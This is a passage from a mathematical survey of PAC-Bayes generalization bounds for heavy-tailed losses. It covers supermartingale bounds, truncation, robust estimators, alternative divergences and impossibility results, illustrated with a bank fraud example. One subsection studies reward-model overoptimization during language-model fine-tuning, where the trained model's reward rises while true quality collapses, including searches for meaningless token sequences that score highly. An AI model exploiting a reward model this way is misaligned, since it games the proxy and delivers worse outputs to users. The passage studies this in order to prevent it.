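The last row replaces (t/2)(ℓ² + m) with (t/6)(ℓ² + 2m), using the inequality exp(x − x²/6) ≤ 1 + x + x²/3. Chugg and colleagues derive this version and describe it as tighter than their one-sided bound. Here it is tighter on typical samples but much looser when the sample contains the rare loss.

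The observed squares are useful for a lower limit on the risk, which the one-sided bound cannot give. A single large loss s raises the sample average by s/n, but it also raises the gap to at least (s/n)·√(2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))), even at the best t, so one loss cannot produce a lower limit above zero. If all the losses are zero except for k equal ones, the lower limit can be positive only if k exceeds 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ)). For the bank's posterior at 95% confidence, k must be at least nine.

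The squares also affect the choice of posterior. Haddouche and Guedj propose minimising the computable part of the bound, which amounts to replacing each loss ℓ with ℓ + tℓ²/2. At t = 0.0043 per dollar, a $50 loss counts as about $55 and a $5,000 loss as about $59,000. The minimising posterior therefore puts less weight on rules with occasional large losses in the sample. The minimised expression omits m(h), so the analyst needs a limit on m(h) that covers every posterior under consideration.

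### Inserting a hypothesis-dependent range

Under the HYPE condition, the loss of h never exceeds K(h), so m(h) ≤ K(h)². The corollary then becomes

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + D/λ + (λ/(2n))·E_Q[ (1/n)Σℓ(h,z_i)² + K(h)² ].

The last term averages squares over the posterior, whereas the original theorem averages an exponential over the prior. In the earlier example, the posterior is on two of the $200 rules, so the $5,000 rule that pushed the gap to $176 no longer contributes to this term. The new gap at the best λ is between $17.23 and $24.36, depending on the observed squares.

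As in the one-sided bound, this improvement comes from subtracting each hypothesis's penalty before averaging over the prior, which does not require a supermartingale. An analyst who knows K(h) can subtract Hoeffding's λ²K(h)²/(8n) instead, which gives $8.61. Haddouche and Guedj's HYPE corollary covers only one n, because it sets λ = n^α and t therefore changes with n. They also describe the corollary as valid at all sample sizes, which would be true if t were fixed.

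### Averaging over λ

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, had already proved a bound for unbounded losses that needs only second moments. It applies to any function f of n independent observations, which need not have the same distribution. Let S be the sample and S^(k) the same sample with a fresh draw in place of observation k. Their measure of variation is

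V = Σ_k E[ (f(S) − f(S^(k)))² | z_1, …, z_k ].

V is called semi-empirical because it depends on both the sample and the unknown distribution. When f is the average loss, V equals the sum of observed and expected squares in Haddouche and Guedj's proof, divided by n².

The two results differ in how they treat λ. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári average the exponential over a Gaussian distribution of λ, a technique known as the method of mixtures. The average behaves almost as if the analyst had chosen the best λ for the sample at hand. In Rivasplata (2021), *A note on a confidence bound of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári*, which gives short proofs, the result takes this form: for any y > 0 and x = ln(1/δ) ≥ 1, with probability at least 1−δ,

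|E_Q[f(S) − E f(S)]| ≤ √( 2(E_Q[V] + y)·[ KL(Q‖P) + x + (x/2)·ln(1 + E_Q[V]/y) ] ).

Haddouche and Guedj call the earlier bound tighter than their own because their bound requires t to be fixed beforehand. If they could optimise t for each sample, their bound would be slightly tighter than the earlier one.

The parameter y replaces λ as the number to fix in advance, and it has the units of a squared loss. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári suggest y = 1/n² for any problem. Suppose the bank's observed and expected squared losses both average 400 squared dollars. On 1,000 payments, y = 1/n² gives a gap of $6.21 if the bank counts in dollars and $7.78 if it counts in cents. The gap can be reduced because the factor x in front of the logarithm enters only in the last line of Rivasplata's proof, where a factor of 1 is enough. Replacing x with 1 reduces the $6.21 gap to $4.10, and also setting y close to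 a tenth of V reduces it to $2.94. Haddouche and Guedj's gap is $2.44 if the best t is known in advance.

Both statements of the theorem assume a fixed rule for choosing the posterior from the data, so they do not cover an analyst who tries several rules and keeps the one with the lowest bound. A small rearrangement of the proof removes this restriction. The rearranged proof applies the change-of-measure inequality at each λ before taking any expectation, then averages over λ and applies Markov's inequality to the prior average, which is the same for every posterior.

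In one application, the analyst knows the expected squares and doesn't have to assume them. Suppose a bank's old system chose among several checks at random, with known probabilities, and the bank wants to know how a new system would have performed. It can weight the reward from each past choice by the new system's probability of making that choice divided by the old system's, then divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. These weights can be extremely large, but the bank knows their distribution because it knows both systems. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use this distribution to derive a lower bound on the new system's expected reward, for rewards between 0 and 1, without capping the weights.

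### A bound without λ or y

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues remove the parameter by splitting the possible samples into slices, as they did for light-tailed losses. The slices now depend on both the KL divergence and the sum of squares. They start from a martingale bound by Wang and colleagues (2015), which already had the smaller constants and covered all sample sizes, at the cost of an extra 2 ln(n+1) in the penalty. Define

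σ_n² = (1/n)Σ E_Q[ ℓ(h,z_i)² + 2m(h) + 1 ] and ξ(n) = 2en(n+1)²·ln(en).

Then, with probability at least 1−δ, for every posterior with σ_n²·KL(Q‖P) ≤ n,

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + (2/√6)·√( σ_n²·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(n)/δ))/n ).

The proof counts n(1 + ln n) slices, but there can be about n²(1 + 2 ln n). The constant is still large enough because ξ(n) includes a factor of (n+1)² from the 2015 bound that Ville's inequality makes unnecessary. The proof also rounds the KL divergence up to a whole number, so the bank's KL divergence of 0.71 becomes 1 in the condition on σ_n².

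The bound has no λ, but the unit of measurement acts as a hidden parameter, because σ_n² adds 1 to a squared loss. With the same figures as before, the gap is $4.94 if the bank counts in tens of dollars and $14.51 if it counts in hundreds. If it counts in cents, σ_n² is about 12 million, the condition fails and the theorem gives no bound. The bank has to choose the unit before it sees the data, and a good choice requires some idea of the size of the losses.

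### A recipe for bounds at all sample sizes

Chugg and colleagues show that one argument produces most known PAC-Bayes bounds in an anytime-valid form. The argument starts with a nonnegative process for each hypothesis that stays below a supermartingale with initial value at most 1. It averages these processes over the prior, then applies a change-of-measure inequality and Ville's inequality. Haddouche and Guedj's proof is an instance of this argument, and proving a new bound only requires finding a process that meets the same condition.

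Supermartingales recover Catoni's bound for bounded losses, the sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma bounds, the second-moment bounds and an improved form of the HYPE theorem. The anytime version of each of these bounds holds at every sample size and is exactly as tight as the original at the sample size the analyst tunes λ for.

In 2023, Chugg and colleagues left open the problem of finding an explicit anytime-valid bound that assumes only a finite moment of order p, with p between 1 and 2. The same method solves this problem, at least for upper bounds on nonnegative losses. By the inequality behind Aminian's bound, exp(tΣ(R − ℓ_i) − n·t^p·M_p/p) is a supermartingale, so the gap is at most D/(tn) + t^(p−1)·M_p/p for all n simultaneously.

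The recipe recovers a bound by Jang and colleagues (2023) that uses a betting game for losses in [0,1]. Each observed loss ℓ multiplies the wealth on hypothesis h by 1 + b(ℓ − R(h)), where b must lie between −1/(1−R(h)) and 1/R(h) to keep the wealth nonnegative. Negative bets increase the wealth when losses are low and give the upper limit on risk, but they are safe only if the loss is bounded above. Positive bets are safe for any nonnegative loss, so they give a lower limit on the risk without assuming a finite second moment.

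Some older bounds do not fit the supermartingale pattern. The Seeger bound and its relatives, including those of Maurer and of Germain and colleagues, limit a convex function of the empirical and true risk instead of their difference. The exponential of such a function does not split into one factor per observation, so its expected next value is hard to compare with its present value.

Chugg and colleagues handle these bounds by working backward in time, from larger samples to smaller ones. The average loss on n observations equals the mean of the n averages obtained by leaving out one observation at a time. A convex function of the full average is therefore at most the mean of that function applied to the n smaller averages. This makes the function a reverse submartingale, meaning that its expected value does not fall as the sample shrinks, so a version of Ville's inequality applies. The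 data must be exchangeable (every ordering is equally likely), and the loss function cannot change over time.

Requiring the bound to hold at all sample sizes now makes it looser. The proof applies a separate bound from each power of two onwards, which adds at most 2 ln ln(2n) + 1.3 to D. This is about 5.3 at 1,000 observations and 6.6 at a million. The bound also uses the λ that suits the last power of two, so at n = 1,023 it can be almost twice as large as the original. An analyst who only needs the bound for samples of size n₀ or more can avoid both increases, but the resulting bound does not tighten after n₀.

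### Fixed λ and convergence

Ville's inequality applies to a single supermartingale, so t must stay fixed as observations arrive. In the one-sided version, the gap is D/(tn) + tM/2. As with λ = n in the bound for log loss, the second term does not shrink as n grows, so the bound never converges to the risk. Haddouche and Guedj compare a fixed t to a fixed step size in stochastic gradient descent. A smaller t lowers the limiting gap but makes the bound looser in small samples.

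There are several ways to restore convergence. If the risk is the same for every observation, t can follow a decreasing schedule, such as t_i proportional to 1/√i. The empirical risk then becomes a weighted average in which early observations count for more. Another solution is the method of mixtures, which Chugg and colleagues apply to sub-Gaussian losses. (Their printed formula lacks a factor of 2 in front of D, so it is too small.) Applied to the one-sided second-moment process, a Gaussian with variance β, restricted to positive t, gives the following gap at all n:

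√( 2·(M + 1/(βn))·(D + ½·ln(1 + βnM))/n ).

A third option needs no supermartingale. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that any bound for a single sample size becomes anytime-valid if the analyst gives sample size n the error probability 6δ/(π²n²), the same split of δ as for infinitely many slices. This adds 2 ln(πn/√6) to D. The table compares the methods for √M = $20 and D = 3.71, with the parameters of the second, third and fourth rows tuned with n = 1,000 in mind:

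| Method | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best λ, valid at that n only | $5.45 | $1.72 | $0.54 | $0.17 |
| Fixed t | $9.47 | $1.72 | $0.95 | $0.87 |
| t_i proportional to 1/√i | $6.79 | $2.41 | $0.87 | $0.31 |
| Gaussian mixture over t | $8.06 | $2.08 | $0.70 | $0.24 |
| Union bound over n | $10.36 | $3.80 | $1.35 | $0.47 |

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that supermartingales save only a logarithmic term over the union bound and are mainly useful for describing dependent data. The saving is still noticeable at these sample sizes, as the mixture roughly halves the gap from 1,000 payments onwards.

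### Dependent data

The supermartingale proofs don't require independent observations, only that each increment has expected value zero given the past. For dependent data, the risk in the bound becomes the average of the conditional risks R_i(h), where R_i(h) is the expected loss on observation i given the earlier ones. For fraud-detection rules, this average measures how the rules performed over the period, but bounding it doesn't limit the loss on the next payment if fraud patterns have changed.

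The second-moment assumption also becomes conditional. If a wave of fraud raises the expected squared loss from 400 to 10,000 squared dollars, the analyst's limit has to allow for the increase. Mixtures and a fixed t both work when the conditional risk changes over time, but a decreasing schedule does not, because it would bound a weighted average of the conditional risks.

Haddouche and Guedj go further and let the prior change as well. In their online bound, the prior P_i for observation i can depend on all the earlier observations, and each observation has its own posterior Q_i. With probability at least 1−δ, for all n and all sequences of posteriors,

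(1/n)Σ E_{Q_i}[R_i(h)] ≤ (1/n)Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(h,z_i)] + ( ΣKL(Q_i‖P_i) + ln(1/δ) )/(tn) + (t/(2n))Σ E_{Q_i}[ (ℓ(h,z_i) − R_i(h))² + Var_i(h) ],

where Var_i(h) is the variance of the loss on observation i given the past. The KL divergences add up, so the bound favours posteriors that move little from one observation to the next.

The sum of KL divergences is zero if the bank chooses each day's rule using only earlier data, because it can then set P_i = Q_i. The bound includes a complexity penalty only when the analyst scores a posterior on observations that helped to choose it. If the conditional second moment is at most 400 squared dollars, the one-sided version of this argument gives a gap of $1.55 on 1,000 payments, however many rules the bank considered and however it chose among them. The guarantee covers the average performance of the sequence of rules, not that of the final rule.

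Haddouche and Guedj also apply their martingale theorem to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees only the reward of the chosen action. The player estimates each action's expected reward by dividing an observed reward by the probability of having chosen that action, and counting zero when choosing another. The regret of an action is the expected reward of the best action minus its own. Suppose the second moment of every reward is at most C, and that in all n rounds the player chooses each action with probability at least ε. With probability at least 1−δ, for every distribution Q over actions, the estimated average regret differs from the true one by at most

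2·√( C·(1 + 2K/δ)·(ln K + ln(4/δ))/(nε) ).

The printed theorem omits C, which appears in its proof. An earlier result for bounded rewards, by Seldin and colleagues (2012), has the constant e − 2, about 0.72, instead of the new result's 1 + 2K/δ. With four actions, this difference makes the new bound about 15 times wider at 95% confidence and about 106 times wider at 99.9%. The earlier result also holds at all times, while the new one holds only at a single n.

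The factor 1/δ appears, instead of ln(1/δ), because Haddouche and Guedj replace the observed squares with a bound from Markov's inequality. They call this step naive and leave a better treatment as an open question.

When rewards are nonnegative, the one-sided bound, which does not use observed squares, gives an upper limit on each action's expected reward. With four actions, √C = $20, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, its gap is at most $5.92 at 95% confidence, compared with $122 for the regret. But bounding regret, like comparing two rules, also requires a lower limit on the reward of the action in question, which the one-sided bound cannot give.

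## Truncated losses, robust estimators and other divergences

The bounds so far use the average observed loss, which a single observation can raise without limit. Truncation and robust estimators restrict the influence of each observation. Other methods keep the average and replace the KL divergence, or change the predictor so that its loss is bounded.

### Splitting the loss at a threshold

Alquier introduced truncation to PAC-Bayes in a 2006 doctoral thesis. Choose a threshold t and write the loss as

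ℓ = min(ℓ, t) + (ℓ − t)₊,

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first part is the clipped loss, with risk R_t and empirical risk r_t. It lies between 0 and t, so bounds for bounded losses apply to it. The second part is the excess above t, and clipped data carry no information about its size. Two losses that agree up to t give identical clipped samples, even if one has a far higher risk. The analyst therefore has to assume a limit on the expected excess. (The softening functions for hypothesis-dependent ranges use a similar split, with K(h) limiting the excess.)

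Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, assume that E[ℓ^p] is at most m_p for some p > 1. The expected excess is the area under the tail probability beyond t, and Markov's inequality limits that probability:

E[(ℓ − t)₊] = ∫_t^∞ P(ℓ > u) du ≤ ∫_t^∞ m_p/u^p du = m_p/((p−1)t^(p−1)).

The note then proposes a refinement that sets every loss above t to zero instead of clipping it to t. This lowers the empirical risk, but it also removes more of the true risk, and the note keeps the same tail term. The correct identity is

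E[ℓ·1{ℓ > t}] = t·P(ℓ > t) + ∫_t^∞ P(ℓ > u) du,

and the note omits t·P(ℓ > t). The right limit is m_p/t^(p−1), because ℓ is at most ℓ^p/t^(p−1) whenever it exceeds t. No smaller constant works, since the loss may take a value just above t. The printed constant, 1/(p−1), is still large enough for p up to 2. For p = 4, it can cover as little as a third of the risk removed.

For the clipped loss, the tail term is correct but larger than necessary. Every x ≥ 0 satisfies

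(x − t)₊ ≤ c_p·x^p/t^(p−1), with c_p = (p−1)^(p−1)/p^p,

and the two sides are equal at x = pt/(p−1). At p = 2 the constant is 1/4 instead of 1. Alquier's thesis obtained c_p with a more elaborate truncated loss, but plain clipping has the same constant.

### The best threshold and the rate

For the clipped loss, convexity of the exponential gives exp(−bℓ/t) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−b))ℓ/t for any b > 0. Using this inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma leads to a bound of Catoni's type. With the tail term added, and b and t fixed in advance,

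E_Q[R(h)] ≤ ( b·E_Q[r_t(h)] + tD/n )/(1 − e^(−b)) + m_p/((p−1)t^(p−1)).

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use a more flexible version that also lets the analyst choose b afterwards, at the cost of a term logarithmic in n. Their numerical comparison corresponds to b = 1, for which 1/(1 − e^(−b)) is 1.58. A higher threshold increases the term tD/n and reduces the tail term. Their sum is smallest at t = (m_p·n/(1.58D))^(1/p), where it equals

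(p/(p−1))·m_p^(1/p)·(1.58D/n)^((p−1)/p).

This shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p), which is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. Alquier used t = √n, which gives 1/√n even when higher moments are finite. Because the best threshold depends on D, an analyst who chooses the posterior from the data needs either the simpler threshold t = (m_p·n)^(1/p) or the slicing technique described earlier.

The rate applies only to the added terms. The bound also multiplies the empirical risk by b/(1 − e^(−b)), so with b = 1 the bound tends to 1.58 times the risk. Letting b shrink as n grows brings this multiplier to 1 but slows the convergence. If the risk stays above zero, the gap between this bound and the risk shrinks at best like n^(−(p−1)/(2p−1)), or n^(−1/3) for p = 2. The second-moment bound reaches n^(−1/2) without truncation.

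A Pareto example shows the difference. Suppose the bank loses money on 5% of payments, and P(ℓ > x) = 0.05·(10/x)³ for x ≥ $10. The average loss is $0.75, the second moment is 15 squared dollars and the third moment is infinite. The table gives the upper limits on risk for D = 3.71, using p = 2 and c_p = 1/4 and assuming that each empirical average equals its expected value.

| Payments | Truncation, b = 1 | Truncation, best b | Second-moment bound, no truncation |
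|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.42 | $1.04 | $1.08 |
| 100,000 | $1.22 | $0.86 | $0.78 |
| 10 million | $1.19 | $0.77 | $0.75 |

With 1,000 payments and b = 1, the best threshold is about $25. The expected excess above $25 is 4 cents, but the tail term is 15 cents because it has to bound the excess for every loss with the same second moment.

Truncation is most useful when the observed losses are close to zero. If every loss in the sample is zero and the analyst has committed to a large b, the bound at the best threshold is m_p^(1/p)·(D/n)^((p−1)/p). For one rule chosen in advance, this matches the risk that can go undetected in an all-zero sample ($1.09 in the earlier example, where the second-moment bound was $1.55), so the bound can hardly be improved.

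### Clipping without a tail term

The second-moment bound also allows clipping without a separate tail term. Its proof uses e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, where x = λℓ/n. The right side is never below 1/2, so the inequality still holds after replacing x on the left with min(x, ln 2). The analyst can therefore clip every observed loss at (ln 2)n/λ, or about 0.69n/λ, and the bound remains valid. The gap stays the same because the assumption about M already accounts for the part of each loss that clipping removes.

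Clipping reduces the effect of a rare loss in the sample. When a sample of 1,000 payments included the one that costs $5,000 under every rule the bank has, the bound rose to at least $6.36. Clipping at about $127 reduces the bound to $1.49, below the $2 the bank earns per payment.

### Holland's robust estimator

Clipping at this level solves the problem for upper limits. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* uses a smoother function that also controls errors in the other direction. Catoni and Ilaria Giulini proposed the function, which for u ≥ 0 is

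ψ(u) = u − u³/6 up to u = √2, and 2√2/3 ≈ 0.94 beyond that.

Holland's estimate of the risk is r_ψ(h) = (s/n)·Σψ(ℓ(h,z_i)/s), where s is a scale fixed in advance. One observation can add at most 0.94s/n to the estimate. For a single hypothesis with second moment at most M, setting s² = nM/(2 ln(1/δ)) keeps the error in both directions below √(2M ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1−2δ. In the earlier example, with δ = 10⁻⁶, this limits overestimation to $3.32, whereas a single loss could make the ordinary average $632 too high.

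Holland's PAC-Bayes theorem makes these assumptions:

- The second and third moments of the loss are at most M and M₃ for every hypothesis.
- Every risk is at most √(nM/(4 ln(1/δ))).
- δ is at most e^(−1/9), about 0.89.

With probability at least 1−δ, for every posterior at once,

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r_ψ(h)] + (1/√n)·[ KL(Q‖P) + ½ ln(8πM/δ²) + M + ν_n − 1 ] + O(1/n),

where ν_n = E_P[exp(√n(R − r_ψ))] / E_P[exp(R − r_ψ)].

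The term ν_n contains the unknown risks, so an analyst cannot compute it. Holland warns that it may grow with n, which could make the rate slower than 1/√n or even prevent convergence. Alquier describes the theorem as very similar to the bounded case, with no slower rate, but this is true only if ν_n stays bounded as n grows. The bound also depends on the unit of measurement, because it adds M to a KL divergence. For the bank's posterior with √M = $20, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ν_n = 1, the main terms come to $12.91 if the bank counts in dollars and $4.00 if it counts in units of $20.

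Holland attributes ν_n to a limitation of the PAC-Bayes method under heavy tails. A more direct argument avoids it. The function ψ satisfies e^(−ψ(u)) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2, which is the inequality the second-moment proof needs. Setting s = n/λ and following that proof gives

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r_ψ(h)] + D/λ + λM/(2n).

This version needs neither ν_n nor a third moment. It is never looser than the unclipped second-moment bound at the same λ, because ψ(u) ≤ u for nonnegative u. The function ψ also satisfies e^(ψ(u)) ≤ 1 + u + u²/2, so the same argument gives a lower bound on the risk with the same gap. Suppose the bank wants to show with 95% confidence that an existing rule costs at least $1 per payment. With √M = $20 and 1,000 payments, the gap is $1.55, so an estimate above $2.55 is enough.

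The experiments in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* test the estimator of a single mean, not the PAC-Bayes bound or its posterior. Holland drew samples of 10 to 100 observations from normal and log-normal distributions, ran 10,000 trials per setting, and gave the robust estimators the true variance or second moment. When the standard deviation was not much smaller than the mean, the new estimator had clearly smaller errors than the empirical mean and was less biased than the median.

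The estimator does badly when the mean is large compared with the spread, because its scale depends on the second moment. For example, with 10 observations, a mean of 40, a standard deviation of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the estimate is about 34, while the ordinary average is typically within 0.2 of the truth. To correct this, Holland estimates the centre from part of the sample, subtracts it from the remaining data, and applies the estimator to the result. This removes most of the sensitivity to the mean but reduces accuracy because each step uses fewer observations.

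Tilted empirical risk reduces the influence of large losses with a logarithm instead of a threshold. For γ < 0 it is (1/γ)·ln( (1/n)Σexp(γℓ_i) ), which approaches the ordinary average as γ goes to zero. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, assume a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2 and obtain the rate n^(−(p−1)/p) when |γ| shrinks like n^(−1/p). Their guarantees cover finite classes or hold on average over samples, so they are not PAC-Bayes bounds. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 observations with added outliers. With 35% Gaussian outliers, the test risk was 0.30 for ordinary training, 0.20 for a tilt chosen from their theory and 0.16 for the best tilt in a grid search. With Pareto outliers, no difference exceeded 0.03. All the results are averages over only three runs.

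### Replacing the KL divergence

PAC-Bayes bounds that use the KL divergence also involve an exponential moment, because the change-of-measure inequality pairs the two, whereas other divergences pair with ordinary moments. Bégin et al., in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds Based on the Rényi Divergence*, give a four-step proof in which another divergence can replace the KL. Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, extend it to heavy-tailed losses and dependent observations.

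Their simplest case uses the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_P[(Q/P)²] − 1. The proof is short. Rewrite the average under Q as an average under P weighted by the density ratio Q/P, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_Q|R − r| ≤ √(E_P[(R − r)²])·√(1 + χ²).

The first factor does not depend on the posterior. For independent data, the expected value of E_P[(R − r)²] over samples is s²/n, where s² is the variance of the loss averaged over the prior. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1−δ and for every posterior at once,

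|E_Q[R] − E_Q[r]| ≤ √( s²(1 + χ²)/(nδ) ).

The bound works in both directions without an exponential moment, but it depends on 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). The table shows what this costs the bank, whose posterior has 1 + χ² = 2.08, with s and √M both equal to $20 and n = 1,000:

| δ | Chi-squared bound | KL second-moment bound (upper limit only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $4.08 | $1.72 |
| 0.000001 | $912 | $3.41 |

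The chi-squared divergence also grows faster than the KL divergence as the posterior concentrates. If the analyst selects one of a million equally weighted rules, 1 + χ² is a million, while the KL divergence is 13.8. At δ = 0.05, the gap is $2,828 with the chi-squared divergence and $3.67 with the KL divergence.

Alquier and Guedj also prove a family of bounds that replace the variance with a moment of order q and √(1/δ) with (1/δ)^(1/q). If the loss is sub-Gaussian, every moment is finite, and choosing q in proportion to ln(1/δ) restores logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. If the loss has only a few finite moments, a two-sided bound on the ordinary average must depend polynomially on 1/δ because of the large overestimates discussed earlier.

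The method's main advantage is that it needs only a bound on the variance of the average, which can be obtained even for dependent data. If the dependence between distant observations fades quickly enough, that variance still shrinks like 1/n. Alquier and Guedj use this to derive a bound for predicting a time series from its previous value with squared error. The bound requires the series to have a finite sixth moment and, as far as they knew, was the first of its kind that assumed neither boundedness nor exponential moments.

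Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues try to recover logarithmic dependence on δ under a variance assumption, by writing the second moment as variance plus squared risk and moving the risk to the left side. At the settings of their comparison (n = 10,000, σ² = 1, χ² = 200, δ = 0.025 and an empirical risk of 0.025), their formula gives about 0.17 and the chi-squared bound gives 0.92. But their proof assumes that the variance of the loss over both the posterior and the data is at most the largest variance of any single hypothesis. This is false when the posterior mixes hypotheses with different risks. Two rules with constant losses of $0 and $10 each have zero variance, but an equal mixture of them has a variance of 25. For the proof to work, σ² must also cover the variation in risk across the posterior.

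### When a KL limit fails to control reward

A related problem arises in fine-tuning language models. Developers often train a model to score higher on a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. They penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the original to keep the two close. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this penalty can fail, a result it credits to Kwa and colleagues (2024).

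Suppose the probability of a reward above x under the original model is exp(−√x). A new model moves probability w onto responses with rewards above x and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by about wx, while the KL divergence is about w√x. With w = 0.1/√x, the divergence stays below 0.1 while the average reward rises by about 0.1√x. The gain is about 10 for x = 10,000 and 100 for x = 1,000,000, so the average reward can grow without bound even when the KL divergence is limited.

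Zhang, Li and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α−1))·ln E_P[(Q/P)^α],

which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. In the example with x = 10,000, the KL divergence is about 0.09 and the order-2 divergence is about 86. They prove that a limit on D_α does limit the gain in reward for sub-Weibull rewards, whose tail probability is at most 2·exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some scale K. Rewards with θ < 1 have no exponential moment, although all their ordinary moments are finite. The limit is loose, however. For α = 2 and θ = 0.5, it is at least 8.9 times the scale of the reward's tail even when the two models are identical and the gain is zero.

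The choice of divergence also changes the best policy. Under a KL limit, the best policy multiplies the original probabilities by an exponential of the reward, while under an order-2 limit it multiplies them by the reward's excess over a cutoff. The posterior that minimises Alquier and Guedj's chi-squared bound has the same form as the order-2 policy. Its density relative to the prior is proportional to how far a hypothesis's empirical risk falls below a cutoff, and hypotheses above the cutoff get no weight.

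In the first fine-tuning experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a smaller reward model, and measured quality with a stronger one. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and levelled off. A second experiment, in which the model searched for meaningless token sequences that the reward model scored highly, showed a similar pattern for orders 2 and 4.

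These experiments don't fully separate the effect of the penalty's type from that of its strength. All the runs used the same penalty coefficient, and for any pair of models the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence. A larger KL coefficient might also have prevented some of the collapse.

### Capping log loss by changing the predictor

Prediction smoothing gives log loss an upper limit by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, so that every outcome keeps some minimum probability. If p(y) is the model's probability for token y (a word or part of a word) and V is the size of the vocabulary, the smoothed probability is

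p̃(y) = (1−a)·p(y) + a/V, with a between 0 and 1.

The smoothed loss is at most log₂(V/a) bits, and its range is log₂(1 + (1−a)V/a). Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −log₂(1−a). With GPT-2's vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens and a = 0.01, the range is 22.2 bits and the largest increase is 0.015 bits. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits, so a bound below that shows that the model has learned something that generalizes to new text.

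The range is now small enough for Hoeffding's lemma, but the KL divergence is a problem for large models. If the prior gives probability 2^(−B) to a model with a B-bit description, putting all the posterior weight on that model gives a KL divergence of B·ln 2. A model with 124 million parameters stored at 16 bits each then has a gap of about 206 bits per token on 8 million independent documents. Compressing the model to 100 kilobytes would reduce the gap to about 4.1 bits per token.

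*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) combines smoothing with strong compression. It obtains a bound of about 12.1 bits per token for a compressed GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, 3.5 bits below uniform guessing. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) uses martingales to count tokens instead of documents as data points, and reports non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. In the example above, counting 9 billion tokens would reduce the gap for the uncompressed 124-million-parameter model from 206 bits to about 6. But the token-level bound covers the expected next-token loss averaged over contexts in the training text, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound for new documents.

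If the developer deploys the smoothed model, the bound covers that model's loss without any assumption about the tail. Clipping a monetary loss still requires a moment assumption to cover the remainder, because the bank pays the full $5,000 even when the clipped loss is $127. Similarly, the smoothed model's bound doesn't cover the original language model, whose expected log loss is infinite if it ever assigns zero probability to a token that can occur, however low that bound is.

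## What must be known about the tail before seeing data

Except for losses whose formula caps their value, every upper bound so far has needed a number from outside the sample: a range C, a function K(h), a variance proxy, or a limit M on the second moment. Better proofs have made these numbers smaller or weaker, but no proof can remove the need for them, because the same problem arises outside PAC-Bayes. With a single hypothesis, the KL divergence is zero and a PAC-Bayes bound becomes an ordinary upper confidence limit on one mean. For unbounded losses, no such limit works for all distributions.

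### A loss the sample does not contain

Let U be any rule that turns n observations into a finite upper bound on the mean, and let F be any distribution of losses. Because U is always finite, there is some number B that U exceeds on at most 1% of samples from F. Now change F slightly, so that each loss equals a fixed amount A with probability 1/(2n) and is otherwise drawn from F.

The new mean is at least A/(2n), which is larger than B if A is larger than 2nB. But a sample of n observations contains no replaced loss with probability

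(1 − 1/(2n))^n ≈ e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61,

and such a sample is exactly a sample from F. On 99% of these samples U is at most B, and so below the true mean. A limit that should fail 5% of the time therefore fails about 60% of the time.

For the bank with 1,000 payments, a loss of $50,000 with probability 1/2,000 adds $25 to the average cost, but about six in ten samples don't contain such a loss. If the extra loss is made rarer and larger, the share of samples without it approaches 100%.

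Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result. It applies to any family of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. For any bounded function of the data, such as the indicator that a test rejects, the largest possible expected value over the members with mean m is the same for every m, and so is the smallest. A test of whether the mean is zero, with a 5% limit on false rejections, therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting when the mean is a million. The theorem also holds when the analyst decides during data collection when to stop.

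*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the theorem with upper limits for nonnegative variables in mind. Nonnegative losses do not quite meet the second condition, since their means cannot be negative, but the argument above still applies to them because it only raises a mean. Lower limits, however, can be estimated without a moment assumption. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2026) does this for the mean of a nonnegative revenue, while keeping the chance of overestimation small. Its estimate is the lowest mean among distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the observed data.

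Assuming that the variance is finite, or even that every moment is, does not help. The replaced loss A is a finite number, so the changed distribution has all the moments that F has. The analyst has to assume the value of a moment, or at least a bound on it.

### The least a bound can promise under a known cap

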